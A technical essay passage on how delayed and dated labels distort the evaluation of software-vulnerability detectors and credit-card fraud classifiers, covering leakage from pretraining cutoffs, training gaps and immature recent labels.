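| Flagged, flaw reported later | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Flagged, harmless | 2 of 90 | 2 of 90 |
| Precision with labels from the end of 2020 | 30% | 67% |
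| Detection rate with labels from the end of 2020 | 75% | 100% |
| MCC with labels from the end of 2020 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Precision with labels from 2026 | 80% | 67% |
| Detection rate with labels from 2026 | 80% | 40% |
| MCC with labels from 2026 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Model A finds eight of the ten flaws, but five of its correct warnings count as false alarms under the labels available at the end of 2020. A team that chose by MCC would pick B in 2020 and A in 2026. Dated test labels can therefore reverse a ranking as well as lower a score. They favor models that flag flaws people would soon have found anyway, although a model is most useful when it finds flaws that people would not have found soon.

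Still, the 2020 scores help predict how the models would fare in use. Reviewers who could confirm only three of A's ten alarms might well have stopped using the model.

### A timeline of yearly tests

Paramitha and colleagues turn an ordinary dataset into a series of yearly experiments:

1. They give each code fragment a date, which is the day the National Vulnerability Database published the flaw it belongs to. The harmless fragments come from the same code changes as the vulnerable ones, so they get the same dates.
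2. They choose a year t and remove every fragment dated later.
3. They use 80% of the remaining fragments for training, 10% for validation and 10% for a same-period test.
4. They test the trained model on the held-out 10%, and then on the fragments dated in the following 12 months.
5. They move on to the next year and train again.

The periods are calendar years rather than releases because a new release is often the one that fixes a flaw, so its date depends on the flaw's disclosure. Periods shorter than a year brought too few new labels to change the models.

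The data come from the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, the PDF library Poppler and a collection built for an earlier detector, VulDeePecker. The five models are neural networks of different designs. CodeBERT and LineVul are transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. ReGVD represents code as a graph, Code2Vec uses the code's syntax tree, and VulDeePecker processes code as a sequence.

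Recall, the detection rate, was significantly higher in the same-period test for three of the five models. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) was 0.002 for CodeBERT, 0.004 for ReGVD and 0.006 for LineVul. Testing five models raises the probability of getting a low p-value by chance, so Paramitha and colleagues required p to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01. For these three models, they estimate that a randomly chosen same-period result would have higher recall than a randomly chosen next-year result 70% to 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Precision did not differ significantly for any model.

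### Forty tests for improvement

A model that learns from a growing dataset should get better over the years. Paramitha and colleagues looked for such a trend in the next-year results with the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of years:

S = (pairs in which the later year scored higher) − (pairs in which it scored lower)

Five models, four datasets and two measures make 40 tests. The paper reports one significant improvement, in VulDeePecker's recall on its own dataset (p = 0.01). CodeBERT's precision on Linux also has a printed p-value of 0.01, but the paper lists it as "no trend".

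This looks like a mistake, but rounding can explain it. The cut-off was 0.05/4 = 0.0125, because each model faced four datasets. Linux has eight yearly tests, which make 28 pairs, and CodeBERT's S was 21. With 28 pairs and no ties S would be even, so at least two years must have had equal precision. For a single tie between two years, the standard formula gives:

variance = (8 × 7 × 21 − 2 × 1 × 9) / 18 = 64.3

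Z = (21 − 1) / √64.3 = 2.49, so p ≈ 0.0126

That rounds to 0.01 but narrowly misses the cut-off, so "no trend" is correct under the rule. But this doesn't show that CodeBERT's precision failed to improve, since the result is about as strong as the one listed as significant.

Most of the other tests had little chance of detecting an improvement. Poppler has at most five test years, one of them with a single fragment. Even if a score had risen every year, p would have been about 0.03, so none of Poppler's ten tests could have reached the cut-off. If the other 30 tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is up to about 31%, so the single improvement is weak evidence of learning.

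The 39 other results are also weak evidence against it. On Linux, four of the five models already had high average precision and recall, which left little room for improvement. The Linux series also has an odd starting point, because the 2011 models were trained on nine fragments and tested on 9,456 from the next year. Paramitha and colleagues conclude that most of the models are not learning, but the series are too short to support that.

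### Fragments that never change their label

Despite the study's title, no fragment in the main experiment changes its label. Each fragment has one date, and it is absent from the data before that date and has its final label afterwards. The method therefore leaves out believed negatives in both training and testing, much as Jimenez did in the third training set described earlier.

The lower recall in the next-year test could have other causes. A function written in 2005 counts as code from 2014 if its flaw became public in 2014. The next-year test can contain different kinds of flaw, or flaws in parts of the project that the training data barely covers. The same-period test comes from the same years as the training data and may include functions from the same code changes the model trained on. The comparison resembles one between a random split and a chronological split, so it provides little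 evidence on whether test labels should be dated.

Paramitha and colleagues acknowledge that the label date is only a stand-in for the date the code was written, which their datasets do not record. They argue that this is good enough, since the code must have existed before anyone reported a flaw in it. That argument justifies including the code fragment in the data from before the report, labelled "harmless", but they did this only in an additional experiment.

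### The same alarm as a hit and as an error

In the additional experiment, Paramitha and colleagues added the fragments found vulnerable in the following year to the same-period test, labelled as harmless. Recall stayed the same for most models and datasets, as it should when a test gains only items labelled harmless. Precision fell because the models flagged most of the added fragments, but the researchers don't report by how much.

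The added fragments are the vulnerable ones from the next-year test. Flagging them counts as correct in that test but as a false positive in the same-period test. The models were right about the code, so the fall in precision came from the labels.

The size of the fall would also depend on how many believed negatives went into the test. On average, the vulnerable fragments in the Linux same-period test made up about 0.4% of the fragments dated so far, and the believed negatives made up 1.1%. If all of the believed negatives went in, a perfect model that flagged only the truly vulnerable fragments, and all of them, would have had a precision of about 27%, because some of its correct alarms would have been counted as false. That figure is too low, because the test held only a tenth of the older fragments. But even with only a tenth of the believed negatives, the perfect model's precision would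 have been about 78%.

The same error has occurred in tests of AI agents, language models that can run commands and work through a task alone. The benchmark *CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent a description of one of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. A crash in the repaired version counts as a failure. The agents caused 759 such crashes, and 35 of the inputs still crashed the latest version of the software. Those 35 inputs exposed nine distinct flaws that nobody had reported and that had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

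A crash also gives a developer evidence to check the same day, whereas a classifier's alarm only raises a suspicion. An agent that supplies a working input can confirm a flaw in code believed to have none, without waiting years for somebody else to find it. This is already happening on a large scale. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software flaws, draws on about 2,600 public vulnerability records that credit a system based on such models with the discovery. Dating the test labels means assuming that the reports would have arrived at the same time without the model, which becomes less realistic as models produce more of them.

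The crash test can also pass inputs that trigger the wrong flaw. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined 1,286 inputs from a newer model, GLM-5.3, that had passed the test. They judged that 89 triggered a different flaw from the intended one and found too little evidence to decide on another ten. Counting only the inputs judged to trigger the intended flaw lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

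### Choosing the test labels

Mature labels are better for deciding which model finds more flaws, or for measuring how much look-ahead leakage inflates a score. Dated labels are useful for predicting how many alarms a team could confirm by a given day. Both kinds of label can be used to score the same verdicts, so a researcher doesn't need to train anything twice. The difference between the two scores gives the number of early correct warnings, which was five for model A. This number is worth reporting separately because it counts the flaws that a model would have found before people did.

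Mature labels can mislead in a study that covers many years. People have had less time to find the flaws in newer code, so a model that performs equally well throughout would seem to raise more false alarms in recent years. Labelling every item after the same wait, for example three years from its release, makes the years comparable but excludes the most recent ones. Statistical corrections for missing labels are another option, but they require their own assumptions.

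Waiting doesn't make the labels complete either, because some flaws will never be reported. Alarms about those flaws will count as false whatever label date the test uses. Manually reviewing a random sample of the supposed false alarms would estimate how many are correct.

### Models that may have read the answers

Dating the training labels becomes much harder with pretrained language models, which have already been trained on text and code up to a cutoff date. This material can include the report of a flaw, the code change that fixed it and articles about how to exploit it. Giving the model only labels from 2020 does not remove what it has already learned about 2023.

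Paramitha and colleagues left large language models out for this reason. They suggest testing a model pretrained in 2021 on flaws from 2022, a model pretrained in 2022 on flaws from 2023, and so on. When they wrote, such models covered too few years to support firm conclusions.

The experiment by Paramitha and colleagues may itself have look-ahead leakage. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) gives training-data cutoffs between 2019 and 2022 for CodeBERT and two similar models. If the experiment started from the published CodeBERT, as is usual, the version dated 2012 in its timeline had already learned from code collected years later. How much this helped is unknown, because a model trained on code does not necessarily learn which parts of it are vulnerable.

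Training directly on the test answers clearly raises a model's score. When *Chasing Shadows* (2025) mixed 20% of the test data into a small code model's training data, the model's F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on three vulnerability datasets. The paper also asked seven language models to complete commit messages (developers' notes on a code change) and functions from one of these datasets. No model reproduced any of them.

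That second result offers limited reassurance, because the probe can miss text that a model was trained on. When the researchers trained one of the models on 1,000 complete commit messages, it still failed to reproduce any of them. A model could also have learned that a function was vulnerable without being able to reproduce the function.

### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

A more common check compares a model's results on flaws disclosed before its training cutoff with its results on later ones. A clear drop after the cutoff would suggest that the model had benefited from what it read in training. *CyberGym* includes this comparison for four models. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) includes it for two configurations of an agent, Medium and XHigh. The agent is given the patch for a Linux flaw and must write a program that triggers the flaw. The table gives success rates, with the number of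 flaws in brackets.

| Experiment | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (1,419) | 12.5% (88) |
| *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (1,365) | 5.6% (142) |
| *CyberGym*, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 7.7% (1,394) | 8.0% (113) |
| *CyberGym*, o4-mini | 2.4% (1,365) | 2.8% (142) |
| *Patch-to-PoC*, Medium | 48.3% (58) | 45.2% (42) |
| *Patch-to-PoC*, XHigh | 58.6% (58) | 52.4% (42) |

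None of the six differences is statistically significant, but the groups are small. The data are still consistent with an advantage on the older flaws of up to about 26 percentage points for XHigh and about eight points for GPT-4.1, which is most of GPT-4.1's success rate. A strength of the Linux comparison is that its researchers checked the mix of flaws. The hardest kind, which depends on the timing of parallel operations, made up 24% of both groups.

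In these tasks, the agent is given the repair or a description of the vulnerability, so it already knows that the code is vulnerable. Unlike a classifier, it gains nothing from remembering the label, though it might gain from remembering a published exploit.

Experiments on detection, where the label is the answer, are less conclusive. Szolnoki and Antal tested language models on 200 Java methods and compared each model's F1 score on the whole sample with its score on flaws published after its cutoff. The score was higher on the later flaws for GPT-4o (0.528 against 0.488), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.480 against 0.444) and GPT-4.1-mini (0.323 against 0.296). They write that the four strongest models all gained, but their results show DeepSeek-v3 falling from 0.302 to 0.286. They suggest that the older flaws are harder. If so, this could hide a benefit from memory.

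Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, compared 628 Linux samples from 2024 or earlier with 206 from 2025 and found no measurable advantage from earlier exposure. But their best model was right only 52.1% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall on the newer samples.

Other developers of detection systems also tested them on small sets of recent flaws. *VULPO* (2025) uses 31 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, *LLMxCPG* (2025) uses 60 samples, and *Revelio* (2026) uses ten flaws. All three report results in line with those on their older data. Tests this small could reveal a severe drop in performance but would easily miss a moderate one.

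*CVE-Factory* (2026) did find a widespread drop. It tested ten language models on repairing flaws published between May and December 2025, and nearly all did worse on flaws published after the model's release. The paper attributes this mainly to familiarity with the software, since the models found their way around older projects faster. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for the earlier flaws and 10.3 for the later ones. The share of flaws in AI tools was also rising. A model used on a project today can legitimately draw on familiarity with it, but that familiarity would be look-ahead leakage if the researcher treated the model as older than the code.

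A better design keeps the flaws the same and makes them harder to recognise. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that search code for a given type of flaw. *CheckerBench* reworded 100 tasks and then replaced the telltale names. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 could name the exact flaw fell from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recognition fell from 8% to 1% and success by two points. Because the flaws stayed the same, difficulty cannot explain the lower success rates unless the new names made the code harder to understand. Recognition seems to help a little, at least when the agent knows the type of flaw in advance.

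### Clean tests with young labels

Testing only on flaws from after the cutoff prevents a model from remembering the answers, but it makes label delay worse. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the stated cutoffs of the newest models reach June 2026, so their clean test periods contain only a few months of data. DeepSeek, Qwen and some other developers state no cutoff. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), only three of 40 flaws were newer than the documented cutoff of any model tested. The paper deliberately gives no overall before-and-after difference, because that would have counted the same three flaws repeatedly.

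In a test built from recent vulnerability reports, the vulnerable items have reliable labels because somebody has just reported them, but the items labeled harmless have had only months to be corrected. A correct warning about a flaw nobody has reported yet is therefore most likely to be scored as an error in the tests that best protect against memorization. Using repaired code as the harmless class reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since CyberGym's repaired programs still contained unknown flaws. An agent with internet access can also look up a recent report during the test, and *MobileCybench* (2026) treats this risk separately from exposure during pretraining.

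Comparing two versions of a model would help separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. Suppose the older version has a cutoff at the end of 2024 and the newer one at the end of 2025. Only the newer version's training data can include flaws disclosed in 2025, and neither version's can include those disclosed in 2026. If the newer version is better by 15 points on the 2025 flaws and by 10 on the 2026 flaws, about five points may come from the 2025 flaws in its training data. If one year's flaws are harder, both versions would do worse on them, so the effect would largely cancel out. *Test of Time* (2025) compared pairs of models with different cutoffs on mathematics and physics questions and found no drop after the cutoff. Repeating this with vulnerable code would require flaws from both periods, and harmless code whose labels have had equally long to be corrected.

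## Card fraud: quick answers for a few payments, late answers for the rest

A bank labels a card payment as fraudulent or genuine after an investigator checks it, the cardholder disputes it, or nobody complains for so long that the bank treats it as genuine. Investigators answer within about a day but have time to check very few payments. The bank has to wait weeks or months to label the rest.

### From payment to label

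Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how this works in a system modelled on that of a large payment company:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Fixed rules refuse payments that are plainly suspicious.
3. The system authorises everything else. More rules and a classifier then score each authorised payment for risk.
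4. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, label the payments and block any card that a fraudster has used. They look through all recent payments on the card, so one alert can produce several labels.
5. Cardholders report some of the remaining frauds, often after reading a statement.
6. After a set period, such as a month, every payment that nobody has disputed counts as genuine.

If neither the system nor the cardholder notices a fraud, the payment stays labelled "genuine". A refused payment gets no label from disputes, because no money has moved. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unlabelled refusals in its test of fraud models at the payment company Ant International. For eight weeks, the models scored payments to small merchants without stopping any, so that every fraud could still lead to a dispute.

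The delay depends on whether one measures card blocking or fraud reports. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long the bank took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The bank blocked 1% of cards within an hour, 30% within a day and most within a week to ten days. Fraud reports took much longer to reach Ant International. Of the frauds it knew about by 26 October among its April and May 2026 payments, 66% had been reported to it within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a similar range of 30 to 180 days.

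Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* that fraud labels arrive quickly, while most genuine payments get their label only when a fixed period runs out. If a bank trained a classifier on every label it had so far, nearly all of last week's payments in the training data would be frauds.

This makes it hard to judge a model by the labels that have arrived. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, a score based on those labels is biased if a label's arrival depends on the model or on the label itself, and is otherwise only out of date. For card payments, arrival depends on both, so the score is biased.

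### A day in the formal model

In an earlier study, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, turned this routine into a model that researchers can simulate. A classifier trained the evening before scores T_t, the set of payments authorised on day t. Investigators can check k alerts a day, and δ is the label delay in days. Three sets describe what happens:

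- A_t, the alerts, contains the k payments in T_t with the highest estimated probability of fraud.
- F_t, the feedback, contains the labels that investigators assign after checking A_t.
- D_{t−δ}, the delayed labels, contains the labels of all payments made on day t − δ. They arrive together on day t.

At the end of day t, the bank therefore knows the label of every payment up to day t − δ. For the δ days since then, it has only feedback. Both studies mainly use δ = 7 and k = 100, but the 2018 study counts 100 cards instead of payments and adds the other recent payments on those cards to the feedback. The fixed delay is a simplification, since real disputes arrive gradually.

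The main score is the precision among the alerts:

P_k(t) = number of frauds in A_t / k

This score reflects the investigators' experience, since their time is fixed and they may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. It also removes the need to match false positive rates, because every classifier raises the same number of alerts. But the score depends on how much fraud there is. If fraudsters use only 50 cards on some day, at most 50 of the 100 checked cards can be fraudulent. The 2018 study therefore also divides the precision for cards by the highest value possible that day. Finding 40 of the 50 cards gives 40/100 = 0.4 before this correction and 0.8 after it.

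### Labels that the classifier chose

The first dataset covers September 2013 to January 2014, with about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds a day. Investigators who check 100 payments a day see one payment in 1,600. If 70 of those 100 are frauds, fraud is almost 370 times as common in their feedback as in the full stream.

The genuine payments in the feedback are unusual too, because the classifier selected them for resembling fraud. A new classifier trained only on this feedback learns to tell fraud from genuine payments that look suspicious, but it learns almost nothing about the ordinary purchases that make up the rest of the day's payments.

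Statisticians often correct a biased sample with importance weighting, which gives each item the weight

w = P(selected) / P(selected, given this item's features and label)

A payment with a 50% chance of selection then counts one hundredth as much as a payment with a 0.5% chance. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this weighting in the 2018 study, and the precision of a classifier trained on feedback fell from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data and from 73% to 68% on data from 2014 and 2015. They explain that the payments most likely to reach an investigator are also the most likely to be frauds, so the weights reduce the influence of the examples the classifier needs. Some of the loss may instead be due to the different version of the random forest used in the weighted runs. But the same method worked when the researchers picked payments at random from those above €500, where selection depended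 on the amount and not on the label.

Checking payments at random would supply a representative sample without weighting. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because each check of an ordinary payment leaves a risky one unchecked. It would also be slow, since with one fraud in about 525 payments, ten random checks a day would find a fraud roughly every seven weeks.

### Two classifiers instead of one

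The obvious way to use both kinds of label is to pool them in one training set, but the delayed labels then swamp the feedback. In the 2015 study, a week of feedback contained 700 payments, against roughly 2.6 million in the 16 days of delayed labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead train one classifier on each kind and average their estimates:

P(fraud) = ½ × P_feedback(fraud) + ½ × P_delayed(fraud)

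All the classifiers are random forests. For most of them, each tree trains on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of genuine payments. The researchers rebuild the classifiers every day and drop the oldest data, and each system generates its own alerts. The table gives the average precision among the alerts.

| Data | Delayed labels only | Feedback only | All labels pooled | Two classifiers averaged |
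|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, first study | 54% | 61% | 56% | 70% |
| 2014, first study | 55% | 60% | 56% | 66% |
| 2013–14, second study | 50% | 73% | 54% | 75% |
| 2014–15, second study | 57% | 73% | 61% | 77% |

Averaging two classifiers beats pooling by 10 to 21 percentage points, so investigators who check 100 alerts find 10 to 21 more frauds. The gain is 11 to 14 points in a variant that trains a separate model on each day of delayed labels. The second study is the better test because it uses more than 75 million payments and balances the classes in the same way for every classifier, whereas the first study does not balance the feedback.

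Most of the gain in the second study comes from the feedback. A classifier trained only on the feedback was already 12 to 19 points better than pooling. But it was much worse than the averaged pair at ranking the whole day's payments. The probability that it scored a random fraud above a random genuine payment was 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the pair. The system learns from the delayed labels what ordinary payments look like, which improves the ranking a little at the top of the list and a lot further down.

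Dal Pozzolo and colleagues partly attribute the gain to newer feedback, which allows a faster response to concept drift. To test this in their 2015 study, they joined months from different years to create a sudden change. When September 2014 followed October 2013, the advantage over pooling grew from 3 points before the change to 20 points after it. But it shrank from 27 points to 14 in a second series and stayed at 13 in a third. Newer feedback therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the special nature of the feedback probably also matters.

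The experiments may overstate the benefit of the feedback. A real bank blocks a card once it has found a fraud, but the experiments keep the card's later payments because frauds are scarce. The 2018 study removed the card number from the features so that the classifiers couldn't memorise stolen cards. But the features still describe the cardholder's recent spending, and a classifier that has just trained on a card's payments might recognise the next fraud on it. Counting each card only once a day lowers the scores, but the averaged pair keeps a clear advantage over pooling. On the newer data, fraudsters had used 37% of the cards checked with the averaged pair and 25% of those checked with pooling. On the older data, the figures were 35% and 22%. This count still includes cards that reappear on later days, so it doesn't show how much they contribute to the advantage.

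### The gap between training and test periods

Many later experiments leave out the feedback and train only on settled payments. They leave a gap between the last training day and the first test day, equal to the assumed label delay.

Suppose a bank builds a model on the evening of T = 30 June for use from 1 July, and labels take d = 7 days to arrive. The newest fully labelled payments date from T − d = 23 June.

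| Payments | What the bank knows on 30 June | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 23 June | Every label | Yes |
| 24–30 June, on cards that investigators checked | The investigators' verdicts | Yes, preferably in a separate classifier |
| 24–30 June, all others | Perhaps a few early disputes | No |

On 26 June, fraudsters start using stolen card numbers at one online shop, and they make 40 payments by the end of the month. By then, investigators have caught three of those payments. An evaluator who skips the gap trains the model on everything up to 30 June with the labels in the finished dataset, which mark all 40 payments as fraud. If the fraudsters continue on 1 July, the model detects them partly because it was trained on 37 fraud labels that the bank did not yet have.

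The experiment still satisfies temporal sample consistency, but it breaks temporal label consistency.

The chapter *Baseline fraud detection system* in the open textbook Fraud Detection Handbook applies the rule to simulated payments. Its code trains on payments from 25–31 July 2018, leaves out 1–7 August and tests on 8–14 August. For each test day, it also removes cards that the bank would already know were compromised. The three weeks contain 1,792 frauds, about 600 a week, but only 385 remain in the test week after this removal. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues kept such cards in their data.

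Tuning also needs a gap. In the chapter *Validation strategies*, the Handbook chooses a model's settings by training on 11–17 July and scoring it on 25–31 July. Without the one-week gap, the chosen settings could depend on labels that would not have arrived yet.

### When a week is too short

The Handbook calls its one-week delay "simplistic", since customers report some frauds at once, while others stay hidden for months. On 30 June, a company with the reporting delays in Ant International's figures would know about at most 66% of the eventually reported frauds among its June payments. A dataset downloaded at the end of the year marks all of them. With a one-week gap, a model trained on that dataset would use June's payments up to the 23rd, and at least a third of its fraud labels for those weeks would come from reports made after 30 June.

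A gap of 90 days would shrink this share to about 6% for the newest training payments. But those payments would date from 1 April, so the model would miss three months of new fraud. A better solution is to store the date of every report. The researcher can then try both giving each payment its as-of label and leaving out the recent payments that nobody has reported, and compare the results.

The Handbook suggests that researchers can tune the delay during validation. This is risky if they choose the delay that gives the best score. When the file already contains mature labels, a shorter delay usually provides fresher training data, and the score doesn't penalise the use of labels that would not have arrived yet. The tuning will therefore tend to favour delays that are too short. The delay should come from the bank's records of when reports arrived.

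### What skipping the gap is worth

The Handbook keeps the delay at seven days in both chapters, so its results don't show how much the gap lowers the score. The closest measurement is in the 2018 study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, which included an idealised classifier that gets every payment's correct label on the same day. This classifier trains on the most recent δ days, as happens when an evaluator skips the gap. The table compares it with the classifier that uses only delayed labels.

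| Delay | Measure | Data | Instant labels | Delayed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Precision among alerts | 2013–14 | 58% | 50% |
| 7 days | Precision among alerts | 2014–15 | 63% | 57% |
| 15 days | Precision among checked cards | 2013–14 | 27% | 24% |
| 15 days | Precision among checked cards | 2014–15 | 31% | 24% |

Skipping the gap therefore raises precision by 3 to 8 points. With the seven-day delay, the idealised classifier trains on seven days of payments and the other on eight. With the 15-day delay, both train on 15 days, so the lower half of the table is the cleaner comparison.

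Both classifiers here have correct labels but train on payments from different weeks, so the difference between their scores measures the value of newer payments. It doesn't include any effect of wrong early labels, because the formal model assumes that every missed fraud is reported within δ days. The difference is therefore not comparable with the 19-point inflation in the VirusTotal experiment, where only the training labels differed.

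With a seven-day delay, the pair of classifiers that used feedback reached 75% and 77% precision among the alerts, well above the idealised classifier. Although leaving a gap avoids overstating a single classifier's performance, a test that also ignores feedback can make a bank's system look worse than it is. Simulations should therefore include the investigators' feedback.

The effect of a longer delay is harder to judge from this study. When the researchers raised δ from 7 to 15 days, the pair's precision among checked cards rose slightly, from 37% to 38% on the newer data and from 35% to 38% on the older. But they had also doubled the amount of feedback and nearly doubled the number of days with delayed labels, and the extra data apparently made up for the longer delay. Precision would probably have fallen if they had changed only the delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* cites tests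 by Parreira and Prati on eleven data streams, in which performance fell as the delay increased through seven levels.

Late labels also affect the choice of learning method. Amekoe and colleagues compared models that update after every payment with models that retrain on large batches, using delayed labels on artificial data and about 6.5 million real bank transfers. Updating after every payment was not the better option. It should help a model follow new kinds of fraud, but the model can't learn from a payment until its label arrives, which can take weeks.

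### A benchmark with labels two windows late

The benchmark *DynGraphAgentBench* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds label delay into its rules. It tests whether a language model can manage a fraud detection system over time. The model chooses one of eleven detectors for each period, and a separate program trains the detector and records the result. The seven datasets cover card payments, money laundering, bitcoin trades and other networks, including one of online course activity.

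The oldest 20% of each dataset serves as a starting history. The rest forms eight consecutive windows, W_0 to W_7, and the outcome of a window stays hidden for one complete window after it ends. When the controller chooses a detector for W_5, the available data are as follows:

| Window | Role when choosing for W_5 |
|---|---|
| Starting history, W_0, W_1 and W_2 | Training, with mature labels |
| W_3 | Validation, and the newest result the controller can see |
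| W_4 | Finished, but the labels have not arrived |
| W_5 | The detector ranks these items, and the program scores it once |

The newest visible result is therefore two windows old, and the newest training labels are three. The program saves the controller's choice before any training starts and rejects inputs whose field names contain "test" or "oracle". These checks prevent a common shortcut, in which a researcher trains every detector on the current data and lets the agent pick the one with the best score.

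The delayed results did little to help the controller. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on six datasets, with and without access to its earlier choices and their outcomes. It did better with this memory on three datasets and worse on the other three. On the four datasets in the main comparison, average precision (the precision averaged over the whole ranking) was 0.134 with memory and 0.129 without. Nearly all of that difference comes from one bitcoin dataset. Each detector was trained only once per window, so chance could explain the difference.

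The benchmark tests decisions under delay but doesn't measure how much the delay worsens them, since no controller received its results immediately. The windows follow each dataset's timestamps instead of real reporting times. On the card payment dataset IEEE-CIS, each window holds about 59,000 payments, a tenth of the total. All labels of a window arrive together, so the simulation has no investigators who confirm a few frauds the next day. Adding them would bring it closer to the routine that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, and would give the controller some recent labels to react to.

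### Later payments as evidence or as a leak

Like labels, later payments on the same card provide information that wasn't available when a payment was made. They can reveal fraud, for example when a thief makes several purchases within minutes. They can also make a payment look less suspicious, for example when a first purchase abroad is followed only by purchases from the same area.

Nguyen and colleagues use these later payments on purpose. Their model helps investigators decide which cards to block after a payment has been made. It isn't used to authorise payments, which a bank has to do within about a tenth of a second. Since 70% of compromised cards are still in use after a day, investigators usually have time to see what happens next. More than 90% of cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud.

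The researchers worked with 30 million payments from early 2017. They trained on two months, left a one-week gap and tested on April. One neural network received each payment with the four before it. A second, which reads the sequence in both directions, received each payment with the two before and the two after. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision, was 0.336 for the first network and 0.381 for the second. The networks' different designs could explain part of the difference, but later payments also helped a random forest, whose score rose from 0.230 to 0.258 when it received two later payments in addition to the four earlier ones.

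Whether this is leakage depends on when the bank makes its decision. Suppose a thief uses a card at 09:00, 09:04 and 20:00 on 1 July, and the model has to judge the first payment.

| Decision about the 09:00 payment | Later payments the model may use |
|---|---|
| Authorise or refuse it, at 09:00 | None |
| Block the card, at noon | 09:04 |
| Block the card, the next morning | 09:04 and 20:00 |

Reporting the next-morning model's result as the accuracy of authorisation would be look-ahead leakage, even though the data and model are the same. Nguyen and colleagues state that their method is unsuitable for real-time detection. Similarly, DynGraphAgentBench lets detectors use the links among all payments in a window to rank them, which is fair for a review at the end of the window but not for a decision made at the time of each payment.

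Even when a bank reviews a payment after it is made, the test needs to specify when the review happens. Nguyen and colleagues' network receives the next two payments, however long they take to appear. On about 78% of compromised cards, two more payments arrived within a day of the first fraud. On the other 22%, a bank reviewing the card after one day would not have had the full input. The test also excludes cards with too few later payments, including those the bank blocked right after the first fraud. A stricter test would set a review time, give the model whatever payments had arrived by then, and keep every card.

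The score for catching the first fraud on a card shows the same problem. It rose from 0.137 to 0.218 when the model could also see two later payments, but the model can't flag that fraud until both have happened, and the thief may have made them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may disappear in practice. Finding the first fraud late is still useful, because investigators can then correct the labels of unreported frauds that would otherwise enter the next training set as "genuine".

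## Estimating accuracy before all labels have arrived

An evaluator who uses only as-of labels avoids look-ahead leakage but will underestimate fraud in recent months if they count every unreported payment as genuine.

### A month that looks safer than it was

Suppose a bank handles a million payments every month, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. On 30 June it counts the frauds that customers have reported so far. The counts below are invented, but they fit the reporting delays at Ant International.

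| Month of payment | Actual frauds | Reported by 30 June | Apparent fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,000 | 950 | 0.095% |
| April | 1,000 | 900 | 0.090% |
| May | 1,000 | 750 | 0.075% |
| June | 1,000 | 350 | 0.035% |

Fraud seems to have fallen by 63% since March, although nothing has changed.

Retraining on these labels lowers the model's estimates of risk. Let m be the share of a month's frauds that customers have reported, which is 0.35 for June. If customers report all kinds of fraud equally fast, then

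P(reported as fraud | features) = m × P(fraud | features)

A type of payment that is fraudulent 10% of the time therefore looks fraudulent only 3.5% of the time, and a bank that investigates everything above 5% would stop checking it. The model would still rank payments in the right order, unless customers take longer to notice some kinds of fraud than others.

How the measured score changes depends on who finds the frauds. Suppose the model flags 1,000 June payments, of which 700 are fraudulent.

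| | Truth | Only customers report fraud | Investigators also check every alert at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known frauds among flagged payments | 700 | 245 | 700 |
| Known frauds among the rest | 300 | 105 | 105 |
| Precision | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% | 87% |

If fraud labels come only from customer reports, the model appears to raise far more false alarms than it really does. If investigators check the alerts, the estimated precision is correct, but the estimated detection rate is too high because most of the frauds that the model missed are still unknown.

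Unreported frauds also cause errors in methods that choose how much old data to train on. These methods compare recent months with older ones and drop the older ones if the two differ. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem gets worse with more data. A large sample reliably shows fewer bad outcomes in the newest group, but only because they have had less time to appear. The method then keeps only that group, which has the least complete labels. On US mortgages, the error in the estimated default rate rose to 90% as the sample grew.

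### Waiting for the labels

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the model only on payments above a minimum age, such as 90 days. Payments have to be selected by age rather than by whether they have a label, because fraud labels arrive first. On 30 June, the only labelled June payments may be frauds, and any model that flagged some of them would have a precision of 100% on that set.

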